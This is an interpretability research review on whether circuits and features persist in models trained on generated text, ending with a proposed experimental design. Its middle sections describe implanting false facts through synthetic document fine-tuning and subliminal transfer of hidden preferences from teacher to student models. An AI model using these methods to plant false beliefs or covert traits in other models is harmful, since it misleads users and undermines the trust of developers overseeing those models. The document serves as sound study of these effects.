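The results would be more informative if we knew how much synthetic text each model was trained on. If Qwen3 was trained on several times as much as OLMo 2, their close agreement would show that a large amount of synthetic text needn't disturb the features they share. If all four models were trained on about the same amount, the agreement would not be evidence about the effect of synthetic text. Ognev and colleagues don't report these amounts, or how much each model learned from the outputs of a larger one, so their results don't yet support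 either side. Even a large difference would test only the effect of adding synthetic text to human text, since, as with Trinity Large, the human text could have produced whatever the models share.

The choice of test passages also favours agreement. Ognev and colleagues built the dictionary from web pages and checked it on Wikipedia, so the dictionary contains features useful for processing those sources. If one of the four models had learned features for patterns in a teacher model's writing, such as the "Problem:" that opens many of Qwen 3's math rewrites, these passages would rarely have activated them. Comparing the models on synthetic text as well could reveal such features.

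## Comparisons across a training step or between teacher and student

A fine-tuned model has the same architecture as its base model and starts from its weights, so any difference between the two comes from the fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning used generated text, comparing the models shows how such text changes existing structures, but not whether it could have built them. Nearly all the models studied this way were first trained on human writing, and fine-tuning is short, so a circuit may survive simply because nothing removed it. A model trained from scratch on the same generated text might never form that circuit.

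### Model diffing

Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so researchers can often compare an attention head or direction in one model with the same one in the other, and mostly avoid the problem of matching features between unrelated models. One method is to run the same text through both models and patch activations from one into the other. Another is to fit a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the original model and test how well it reconstructs the fine-tuned model's activations.

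A crosscoder fits one dictionary to both models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, studied the version that Lindsey and others introduced in 2024. For each text $x$, the crosscoder computes a single list of values $f_j(x)$ and reconstructs each model's activations from it, using separate directions for the base model and the chat model:

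$$\hat h^{\text{base}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}}.$$

If entry $j$ is useful only for the chat model, its base direction should shrink to nothing. Lindsey and others therefore sorted entries by the relative lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right).$$

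A value near 1 marks an entry as chat-only, a value near 0 as base-only, and a value near 0.5 as shared.

Minder and colleagues found two ways this sorting goes wrong. Both come from the sparsity penalty, which adds $f_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$ for each active entry. In "complete shrinkage", a concept is present in the base model but weaker there, and the penalty for keeping its base direction outweighs the small gain in reconstruction. The base direction shrinks to zero, so the concept looks new. In "latent decoupling", the crosscoder splits a shared concept into separate entries. One shared entry with directions of length 2 and 3 adds $5f_j$ to the penalty. A base-only entry of length 2 and a chat-only entry of length 3, active on the same text, together add the same amount, so the penalty does not favor the shared entry, which is the accurate description.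 Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and chat-only entries that pointed in exactly the same direction.

To detect these errors, they measured how well each supposedly chat-only direction explained the base model's activations. They tested crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Most of the 3,176 chat-only entries in the standard crosscoder failed the test. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only the most active entries, mostly avoided the problem, because splitting a concept in two uses up two of the limited number of active entries. Its chat-only entries included several for different reasons to refuse a request and one for false statements by the user. About 40% of its chat-only entries fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

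Minder and colleagues then added the crosscoder's estimate of the difference to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This closed 78% of the gap in predictions near the start of a response, but only 59% over full responses, where the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct was at least as useful. A crosscoder can therefore show false differences and miss real ones. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested for missed differences on ten models with known quirks from narrow fine-tuning. A BatchTopK crosscoder recovered the relevant entries for at most five models, while a design that reserves space for differences recovered them for all ten.

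In a comparison involving synthetic text, shrinkage and decoupling would exaggerate how many features the text had added. Even a corrected crosscoder can't establish that a feature is new because, as Minder and colleagues point out, it can't distinguish a feature learned in fine-tuning from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs.

### What survives fine-tuning

Early work suggested that most structures survive fine-tuning. In 2024, Prakash and others studied entity tracking, which means keeping track of what a text has said about each object, and concluded that fine-tuning enhances mechanisms the model already has. That year, Kissane and others applied SAEs trained on base models to the chat versions of those models. Minder and colleagues cite work by both teams as part of the evidence that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing structures, but they add that conclusive evidence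 is still missing.

A more recent case involves training on another model's output. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on reasoning traces from the larger model DeepSeek-R1. Unlike the original, it backtracks, meaning it stops partway through a solution, writes something like "Wait", and tries another approach. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates where this behaviour comes from.

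Ward and colleagues ran the base model and the reasoning model over the same 300 reasoning traces and averaged each model's activations at layer 10 from about 13 to 8 tokens before each backtrack. Subtracting the overall average gave one direction for each model, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations increased backtracking about as much as adding the reasoning model's own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model's direction didn't directly raise the scores of words like "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract that the reasoning model has learned to use.

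Here, a representation and a tool both transferred across training on generated text, but the mechanism that uses the representation changed. An auditor who knew only the base model could have found the direction but would not have known what it would later do. The account is also incomplete, because the direction is active through much of the text, even where the model doesn't backtrack, and Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) applied a crosscoder to a base model and a reasoning model and found that many of the features that most suppress "wait" were specific to the reasoning model. Those features need to be checked for shrinkage and decoupling before they can be considered new.

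### Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared how circuits are affected by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with supervised fine-tuning, then continued training the resulting model with reinforcement learning. To find the circuit in each model, they learned a mask that selects the attention heads needed to change an answer when the question changes.

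The original model's circuit had 297 heads, 51.6% of the total. The supervised model's circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original heads. After reinforcement learning, the circuit had about 296 heads and included 68% of the original heads. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves more of the original circuit.

The circuits are so large that much of this overlap could be chance. The model has 576 heads, so a random choice of 265 would include about 46% of the original circuit, and a random choice of 296 would include about 51%. Compared with chance, the supervised model kept very little of the original circuit, and the reinforcement-learning model kept a moderate amount. Interpreting the overlap also requires knowing how closely two mask searches on the same model agree. It is odd, though not impossible, that further training restored heads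 that supervised fine-tuning had removed.

Other studies suggest something similar. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that, on competition mathematics, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers mostly promotes tokens that the base model already ranked highly, while supervised fine-tuning more often promotes unlikely ones. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) cites a finding by Mukherjee and others that reinforcement learning changes only a fraction of a network's parameters. However, the internal changes aren't negligible. Using attribution patching before and after training, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) found that information flowed through more redundant and flexible paths after reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, had weaker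 or inconsistent effects.

These results give some support to treating reinforcement learning separately from synthetic pretraining data, since it seems to work largely with what the model already has. They also suggest that changes in a model's output are a poor guide to changes in its internals. In the experiment by Rojas Nunez and colleagues, reinforcement learning changed the model's predictions more than supervised training did, but changed its circuit less.

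### When the training objective changes

Changing how a model generates text is a more drastic intervention than changing its data. Unlike an ordinary (autoregressive) language model, a masked diffusion model starts from text with hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps, using the context on both sides. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared two 7-billion-parameter autoregressive models with the diffusion models that developers had made from them through further training.

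They used edge attribution patching on examples that both models in a pair got right to find the 1,000 most influential connections for each task. The indirect-object task and the task of giving a year later than another depend mainly on earlier text. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and in infilling it has to supply a missing phrase. The table gives the number of connections the two models share, calculated from the published overlap scores, and the average layer of the influential components before and after conversion.

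| Task | Qwen2.5 to Dream: shared connections | Average layer | Llama 2 to DiffuLLaMA: shared connections | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | About 320 | 17.5 to 20.4 | About 160 | 18.2 to 19.8 |
| Later year | About 450 | 18.7 to 14.4 | About 100 | 17.3 to 11.7 |
| Countdown | About 16 | 16.5 to 4.8 | About 60 | 17.1 to 5.3 |
| Infilling | About 370 | 13.7 to 3.8 | About 35 | 13.1 to 3.9 |

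Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion keeps old circuitry where it still suits the task and reorganises it where the task requires information from the whole text. The change in depth fits this conclusion well, but the shared connections fit it less well, because Dream kept more of them for infilling than for the indirect-object task. The indirect-object task still depended on the shared connections that survived, since removing them reduced accuracy to 28.1%, whereas removing the same number of unshared connections left it at 92.4%.

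Conversion changed both the training data and the objective, so the shifts can't be attributed to either one alone. The results still show that a model can lose an inherited mechanism when a different one suits its new task better. Training on generated text usually keeps next-token prediction as the objective, so there is less reason to expect shifts this large, and a circuit's survival through such training is fairly weak evidence that it is robust.

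### Facts implanted with generated documents

Fine-tuning can also add content that contradicts what a model learned from human text. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied this with synthetic document fine-tuning. In this method, a language model writes a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true, such as that the right oven temperature for cakes is 450°F instead of 350°F. It then generates news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents set in that world. The main experiments fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, usually implanting one claim at a time.

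They implanted 24 false facts of four kinds. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, so nothing it had learned contradicted them. Others were false but conceivable claims about earlier events, such as a golfer's decision to turn down a new league. "Subtle" facts were technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane. "Egregious" facts, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

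Slocum and colleagues tested how the model represented these claims by fitting a linear probe to separate true from false statements of general knowledge, then applying it to the implanted claims. They counted a success only if the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. Success rates were high for every kind of implanted claim except the most egregious.

This probe is easy to satisfy, since telling the model the false fact in its prompt also produced high rates. But the model then often abandoned the claim when challenged, whereas facts implanted with documents mostly withstood challenge, including over several turns of debate with another model. The egregiously false ones were less stable. A model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

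Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether any single direction separates implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 other facts in the test that they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on statements about 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on statements about the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. The true implanted facts are a control, because without them the probe could succeed just by detecting which facts came from generated documents.

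The probe recognised most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events, which were the most plausible ones. Part of its success may have come from the style of the documents, because the probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a statement seems, and the generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than web text. A probe that can separate two sets of facts therefore doesn't establish that the model disbelieves one of them.

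These experiments are encouraging for probing, since a truth probe fitted on ordinary knowledge gave meaningful readings on facts from generated text. But the probe detects what the model has learned to treat as true, whether or not it is true. A generator's mistakes in a synthetic corpus are more likely to be plausible details than obvious errors such as a new law of gravity, and a probe would be least likely to catch the plausible ones. The experiments also relied on a representation of truth that the model had formed before it read any of the documents, so they don't show whether a model trained on generated text from the start would form a similar one.

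### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up a trait that its training text never mentions. Cloud and others reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual setup. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the numbers alone sometimes begins to name cats as its favourite animal.

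Cloud and others explained the effect by the student's having the same initial weights as the teacher. A simplified version of the argument uses squared error. Suppose that both models start from the same parameters and that acquiring the trait has moved the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\Delta$. On an input $x$, the teacher's outputs have then changed by about $J(x)\Delta$, where $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. One step of training the student to match those outputs, with learning rate $\eta$, moves its parameters by $\eta J(x)^{\top}J(x)\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

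$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J(x)^{\top}J(x)\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J(x)\Delta\rVert^{2}\;\ge 0.$$

So the step never points away from the teacher's change, and usually points partly towards it, even if $x$ is a list of numbers. If the student starts from different weights, its derivatives no longer match the teacher's, and the step can point towards or away from the teacher's change. Cloud and others also saw no transfer between independently initialised models, so shared initialisation seemed necessary.

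Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that it isn't. They gave small base models a preference for an animal, trained other models on numbers those models produced, and measured how much more probability each student gave the animal than a matched control did. For many training runs with different settings, the table gives the share of students that exceeded every control and the median gain among those students.

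| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
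| OLMo, different initial weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every condition but was much stronger when the teacher and student came from the same trained model. In Pythia, sharing initial weights clearly helped. In OLMo, transfer was no stronger between models that shared their initial weights but not their corpus than between models that shared neither, so similar training text may also matter. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required long fine-tuning that also damaged the student's general language ability.

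Part of the signal was in simple number frequencies. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, drawing each number as often as the teacher had started a sequence with it. Training on these still produced 40–92% of the same-model transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. Earlier teams had found that shuffling the numbers largely removed the effect in bigger instruction-tuned models, so the signal's form seems to differ between models.

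Tang and colleagues also tested a kind of distillation in which the student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in a detailed comparison of small Pythia variants, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. However, the probabilities can reveal the preference directly by making "bear" more likely where the text doesn't mention animals. When Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's most likely tokens and excluded animal names, some transfer remained within the same model, but almost none from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

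Researchers still disagree about when the effect occurs. The title *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices, but Tang and colleagues also found it when they trained all of a model's weights. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when the teacher and student derive from the same model, though recent work has also found transfer between other models when the queries cover a broad range of subjects.

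### What a student inherits from its teacher

A model pretrained on synthetic text normally starts from random weights, and its teacher often belongs to another family, so the argument from shared initialisation gives no reason to expect the student's parameters to move towards the teacher's. The student could still acquire preferences from patterns in the text, and a corpus of trillions of tokens might transmit them more strongly than a few thousand lists of numbers. But if a circuit in the student resembles one in the teacher, the more likely explanation is that both help to predict the same text.

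Timing probably does little to protect a student from hidden traits. In the experiments with next-token probabilities, Pythia models became able to acquire a preference after 2,000 to 4,000 pretraining updates, or roughly 4 to 8 billion tokens. A student trained on a large synthetic corpus would pass that point early in training.

These experiments measure behaviour, but a student that behaves like its teacher may compute its answers differently. Rojas Nunez and colleagues cite work by König and others on distillation, where a model's surface behaviour can diverge from what transfers internally. The backtracking experiment illustrates how this could happen. The student learned to backtrack from DeepSeek-R1, but it triggered this behaviour partly with a direction from its own base model, which had never learned from DeepSeek-R1.

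Comparing the circuits or features of a student with those of its teacher would directly test whether findings transfer between them, and crosscoders can now compare models with different architectures. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained a crosscoder on 100 million matched pairs of activations from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The second model is a student of a DeepSeek reasoning model, but the paper compares it with an unrelated model instead of its teacher.

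### Choosing what to generate from features and circuits

Developers have also started to use interpretability tools to decide what synthetic text to make. In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) start with a small dataset and a larger collection of text relevant to the task. They run both through a model with an SAE and list the relevant features that are active in the larger collection but never in the small dataset. When the task was detecting toxic requests, the missing features included one for robbery and burglary and one for cheating in exams. A language model then writes candidate examples from a description of each missing feature, and they use the SAE to select those that activate the feature strongly.

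Li and colleagues used features from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to generate a dataset, then fine-tuned three models on it. Scores for detecting toxic requests rose from 39.0 to 49.1 for Llama, from 27.7 to 47.2 for Mistral, and from 51.4 to 68.2 for Qwen2. Qwen2 gained more from data based on Llama's features than from data based on its own.

This result could occur even if the model families didn't share a feature space, though Li and colleagues interpret it as evidence that they do. Each feature reaches the other models only as text, after a language model has described it and written examples. Examples about robbery could help any model detect requests about robbery, however it represents them.

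Circuits can play a similar role. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation*, looked in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for circuits associated with how useful a training example is. They report that steering these circuits during generation produced more varied examples than prompting did and improved the models trained on them. Before generating anything, they tested the circuits as a filter on existing science questions. Training on the 30% of questions kept by the best filter gave 87.7% accuracy, compared with 85.8% for a random 30% and 87.4% for the full set. However, they found the circuits by measuring effects on the model's margin for the right answer, so the circuits may be for answering questions in general.

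Methods like these could restore some of the rare content that generated text tends to lose, but only content for which the SAE has a feature. They also make transfer harder to study, because if a developer selects training text that activates features found in an older model, finding those features in the new model is weaker evidence that models learn them independently.

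## The design of a direct test

A direct test would pretrain models that differ only in whether people or machines wrote their training text, then compare their internals. No published study seems to have done this with language models, though the literature is growing quickly and one may exist. Several studies from 2026 come close to this design.

### The nearest studies

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, compared models' internals but started from models that were already trained. They continued training Pythia-160M and Google's Gemma-2-2B for five rounds, first on text generated by the original model and then on text generated by the model from the previous round. They also trained a control copy of each model for five rounds of the same length on text from the Pile. At each round, they applied an SAE fitted on the original model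 to both copies.

By the fifth generation, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on human text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. The original SAE also fitted the self-trained models worse with each generation. In Gemma, the extra error was slight at layer 5 and large at layer 19. Fine-tuning the SAE on each new model removed most of this extra error.

In Pythia, even after the SAE was fine-tuned, probes that could read only the one, two or five most relevant SAE entries were still less accurate than in the control, while probes that could read every entry were about as accurate. The information was still present but spread over more entries. Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind after fine-tuning.

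Gupte and colleagues explain how reconstruction can recover when single entries don't, using a simplified linear SAE. If the columns of $W$ are the dictionary's directions and $Q$ is any rotation, then

$$(WQ)(WQ)^{\top}=WQQ^{\top}W^{\top}=WW^{\top},$$

so the rotated dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly as before. A property that used to have an entry of its own may now be split between several.

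These results concern drift in models that had already learned from human text. The five generations together used only about 26 million tokens. The models generated text from an empty prompt, without the topics or source pages that developers supply. Each condition had a single training run, so there is no baseline for how much results vary between random seeds. Pythia had also been pretrained on the Pile, so its control run reused pretraining material, which may have exaggerated the gap.

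*It's All Training* (2026), Pleias's paper on its SYNTH dataset, compares models pretrained from scratch, but only on their behaviour. The three 600-million-parameter models shared an architecture, tokenizer and training budget. One was trained on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia repeated about 17 times, and one on educational PDFs. The SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 points higher than the others on multiple-choice tasks and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones, even after the others had extra training in answering questions.

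The study closest to the full design is *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (Dubey, Bouadi and colleagues, 2026), which trained four small transformers to fill in missing database values. The models shared their architecture, initial weights and training budget, but each learned from databases made by a different generator. Before examining the models, Dubey and colleagues measured how much a linked row in another table helps a simple predictor guess a value. The linked row helped noticeably in only one corpus, raising the share of variance explained by 0.072, compared with 0.009 or less in the others.

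They then scrambled the links between tables in a real database. This raised the error of the model trained on that corpus by 83.6% and the errors of the other three by 3.4% to 6.1%, about as much as for an untrained network (4.9%). A property of the data had therefore predicted which model would depend on links. The evidence is observational, as Dubey and colleagues say, because the four corpora also differ in other ways. The study had only one model per corpus and no corpus of real databases. A test on language should likewise measure the data before the models and include an untrained network as a control.

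### The training runs

The proposed design below combines published methods, and nobody has run it. It would train fifteen models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Five would train on human web pages, five on rewrites of the same pages, and five on text that a teacher model generates from scratch. Kang and colleagues used similar categories, but they took the outlines for their synthetic textbooks from web pages. Here, the prompts for text from scratch would name only broad subjects, in the proportions found in the web pages, so the teacher would determine which rare people, places and facts appear.

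The web pages should date from before ChatGPT's release, so that they contain little generated text. Rewrites are rarely as long as their sources, so 100 billion tokens of each would not cover the same pages. The simplest remedy is to fix the set of pages and repeat the shorter corpus until the token counts match, provided this takes only a few passes. All the models need the same tokenizer, trained on an equal mixture of the three corpora. A tokenizer trained only on web text would split words the teacher uses unusually often into more pieces, which would change how repetitive the teacher's text is once tokenized.

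Each run should have its own initial weights and data order. Reusing the same five sets of initial weights for all three corpora could bias the comparison, because some pairs of models trained on different corpora would start from the same weights, while pairs trained on the same corpus would always start from different ones. The shared starting weights alone might make the models in those cross-corpus pairs more alike. Tang and colleagues' work on subliminal learning suggests that shared initial weights can matter, at least in Pythia.

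A second teacher, from another model family, would produce both rewrites and text from scratch, using the same prompts and sampling settings as the first. This adds ten runs. With only one teacher, an unusual feature in the students could come from generated text in general or from that teacher's habits. The two teachers should be about equally capable, because the quality of their text also matters. In small experiments with a fixed amount of real text, Li and Zou found that medium-quality synthetic text helped less than high-quality text.

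Before training, researchers should count the repeated bigrams in each corpus and the number of times the two names in each test fact occur together. They can use these counts to make predictions about induction heads and factual relations, then test the predictions on the trained models.

### Equal tokens and equal loss

After 100 billion tokens, a model trained on generated text will probably have a higher loss on human text than one trained on web pages. Its internals might then differ only because it is at an earlier stage of learning. The test should therefore compare the models twice, once after equal numbers of tokens and once at equal loss on human text.

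Suppose a model trained from scratch on generated text ends with the loss that the web-trained models reached after 20 billion tokens. The equal-loss comparison would use the web-trained models' checkpoints from that point. Training usually ends with a gradual reduction of the learning rate, which lowers the loss, so each intermediate checkpoint needs its own short reduction before the comparison. A difference that disappears at equal loss suggests that generated text taught the same structures more slowly, while one that remains suggests that it taught different structures.

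Frequent early checkpoints are also needed to see when mechanisms form. Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that induction heads will start to form after about 500 updates if each batch contains 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Saving the model every 100 updates for the first 5,000 would make it possible to detect delays that would be missed with Pythia's widely spaced checkpoints.

### What to measure

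The measures range from a mechanism that helps a model predict nearly all text to features that a model may rarely use. Each requires a way to score how similar two models are, and the score expected by chance.

| Structure | Similarity between two models | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Correlation between the strongest scores in each layer | Layers shuffled |
| Indirect-object circuit | Overlap in the roles and layers of its heads | Random circuits of the same size |
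| Linear encoding of facts | Correlation of causality scores across relations | Relations shuffled |
| Probe or steering direction | Success after a linear map carries it to the other model | Map fitted on mismatched texts |
| Rare features | Overlap in which listed concepts each model represents | Random lists of the same length |

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rule for which prefix-matching scores are high enough for a head to count as an induction head. Heads that score above 0.3 always count, and heads below 0.1 never do. Between those values, the cutoff depends on the shape of each model's sorted scores, so a head that scores 0.2 could count in one model but not in another. A comparison between models needs one fixed cutoff and a copying score.

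The circuit for the indirect-object task is a good one to test because researchers have already studied it in GPT-2 and Pythia. The test sentences should use names that are about equally common in all the corpora. Otherwise, a model that has the circuit could still fail the task because a name was rare in its training data.

For facts, the researchers would fit linear relational embeddings and compare their causality scores with the co-occurrence counts for the same corpus. This would also help settle how much a rewritten mention of a fact contributes to forming a linear map. If a relation has 5,000 co-occurrences in both the web pages and the rewrites, but only the web-trained models have a good linear map for it, a rewritten mention must contribute less than an original one.

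Refusal is a poor choice for the probe or steering direction because models learn it mostly after pretraining. A probe that separates true from false statements would work better. Refitting this probe on each model would test whether the probing method transfers. To test whether the original probe itself transfers, researchers can translate its direction from one model to the other with a linear map fitted on both models' activations for the same text.

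Researchers have to choose the rare concepts before training. A few hundred would be enough, such as small towns, minor species and obscure legal terms. The researchers would count how often each concept appears in every corpus, then look for it both with a supervised probe and in an SAE's dictionary.

### Which text to use for the tools

For every model, whatever its training data, researchers should fit a separate SAE and probe on each of the three kinds of text and test each one on all three. Tests on web pages alone could miss features for generated text.

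*PRISM* (2026) compares models before and after mid-training with centered kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two models represent the same inputs. Llama 3.1 changed most on general web text, while Granite 3.3 changed most on school math problems. A researcher who tested only one kind of text could have missed the largest change in one of the two models.

For SAEs, three training corpora and three fitting texts give nine combinations. With five seeds, that makes 45 SAEs at one layer.

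If a dictionary fitted on web pages works poorly on a synthetically trained model but one fitted on the teacher's text works well, the method transfers, but the dictionary needs refitting. If neither works, the failure is harder to attribute to the text used for fitting.

### A transfer score

A transfer score expresses the similarity between corpora relative to the seed baseline. Let $s_{\text{cross}}$ be the average similarity of models from different corpora, $s_{\text{seed}}$ that of models from the same corpus with different seeds, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ the chance level. Then

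$$T=\frac{s_{\text{cross}}-s_{\text{rand}}}{s_{\text{seed}}-s_{\text{rand}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that changing the corpus makes no more difference than changing the seed, and a score of 0 means that models from different corpora are no more alike than chance. With invented values of 0.48 across corpora, 0.60 between seeds and 0.10 for chance,

$$T=\frac{0.48-0.10}{0.60-0.10}=\frac{0.38}{0.50}=0.76.$$

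The similarity between models trained on different corpora would then be about three quarters of the similarity between models that differ only in seed. Without the seed baseline, a reader might take 0.48 to mean that more than half the structure was lost.

The score $T$ depends on the choice of chance level. If shuffled pairs gave a chance level of 0.10 but two untrained networks scored 0.30, using the untrained networks instead would lower $T$ to 0.60. Models trained on generated text may resemble each other more than web-trained models do, so the seed similarity should be the average of the two groups, with both values reported. When the seed similarity is barely above chance, as it may be for SAE features, the denominator of $T$ is close to zero and the score becomes meaningless.

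### Why pairs are not independent

Five web-trained models and five synthetically trained ones form 25 pairs across corpora, but there are still only ten models. If one of them turns out oddly, all five of its cross-corpus pairs shift together. Suppose each model raises or lowers all its similarities by an amount with standard deviation $\sigma_m$, and each pair adds its own variation $\sigma_e$. The variance of the average over the 25 pairs is

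$$\frac{\sigma_m^2}{5}+\frac{\sigma_m^2}{5}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{25}.$$

If both standard deviations are 0.03, the standard error is about 0.020. Treating the pairs as independent would understate it as 0.010. With the correct standard error, the score of 0.76 in the worked example has a margin of about ±0.08, before counting the uncertainty in the seed similarity.

Researchers can avoid the mistake by resampling whole models instead of pairs. They can also test for a corpus effect by shuffling the corpus labels. Ten models can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so if the true grouping separates the models best, the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. The main reason for using five seeds per corpus is that three would allow only ten splits, so the p-value could never fall below 0.1.

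### Checks on the instruments

A difference between two models may come from an unreliable measuring tool. Recent results on SAEs give good reason to worry about this.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, some features were active far more often than others. All four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequently active.

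An SAE will usually lack an entry for a rare concept even if the model represents it, so a missing entry is weak evidence that training on generated text removed the feature. The rare-feature measure should rely mainly on supervised probes, and a missing SAE entry should count only when SAEs for the web-trained models reliably contain it.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones on real language models. In one version, every dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These restricted SAEs performed almost as well as ordinary ones on standard measures.

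| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Good scores on these measures therefore don't show that an SAE has found a model's own features. In the proposed test, restricted SAEs would give a stricter baseline for chance agreement than shuffled pairs. If SAEs on different models agree no more than restricted SAEs do, their agreement isn't evidence of learned features.

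The benchmarks are also noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the tests in SAEBench, the standard collection, five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, and calculated how far apart two single results must be for the difference to be reliable. The required gap in accuracy is 0.035 for sparse probing with one entry, but only 0.004 for *sae-probes*, a newer version that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

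Chanin advises against using two of the tests. They measure what happens when a researcher switches off the entries linked to a concept, and both can give an SAE worse scores the longer it trains. Gupte and colleagues got mixed results from these two tests, which should now count for little. Their sparse-probing result for Pythia is stronger because the loss grew with each generation, but they used the older version of the test. Repeating the measurement with *sae-probes* would take few resources.

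Circuit-finding methods also need to be tested. For *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to have known circuits. During training, they replaced internal values in both the network and the program it was meant to implement with values from another input, and penalised any difference in the results. They also penalised components outside the intended circuit for affecting the output. One model, with six layers of four heads each, has a simplified indirect-object circuit.

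They used 16 of the models to test five circuit-finding methods. ACDC, which tests connections by patching them, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep. A refined version of edge attribution patching came close to ACDC, but the plain version, which Harrasse and colleagues used on their SQL models, did poorly. The proposed test should use ACDC or the refined version, and only after confirming that it finds the known indirect-object circuit. Passing this check would not guarantee success on a language model, because each of these transformers performs a single task and has too few features for superposition. The lack of superposition also means they can't be used to check SAEs.

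### The cost

Training a transformer takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens therefore needs

$$6\times10^{9}\times10^{11}=6\times10^{20}$$

operations, and the fifteen basic runs need $9\times10^{21}$. At $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second on an Nvidia H100 processor, this takes about 6,250 processor-hours. The ten runs for the second teacher would add about 4,170.

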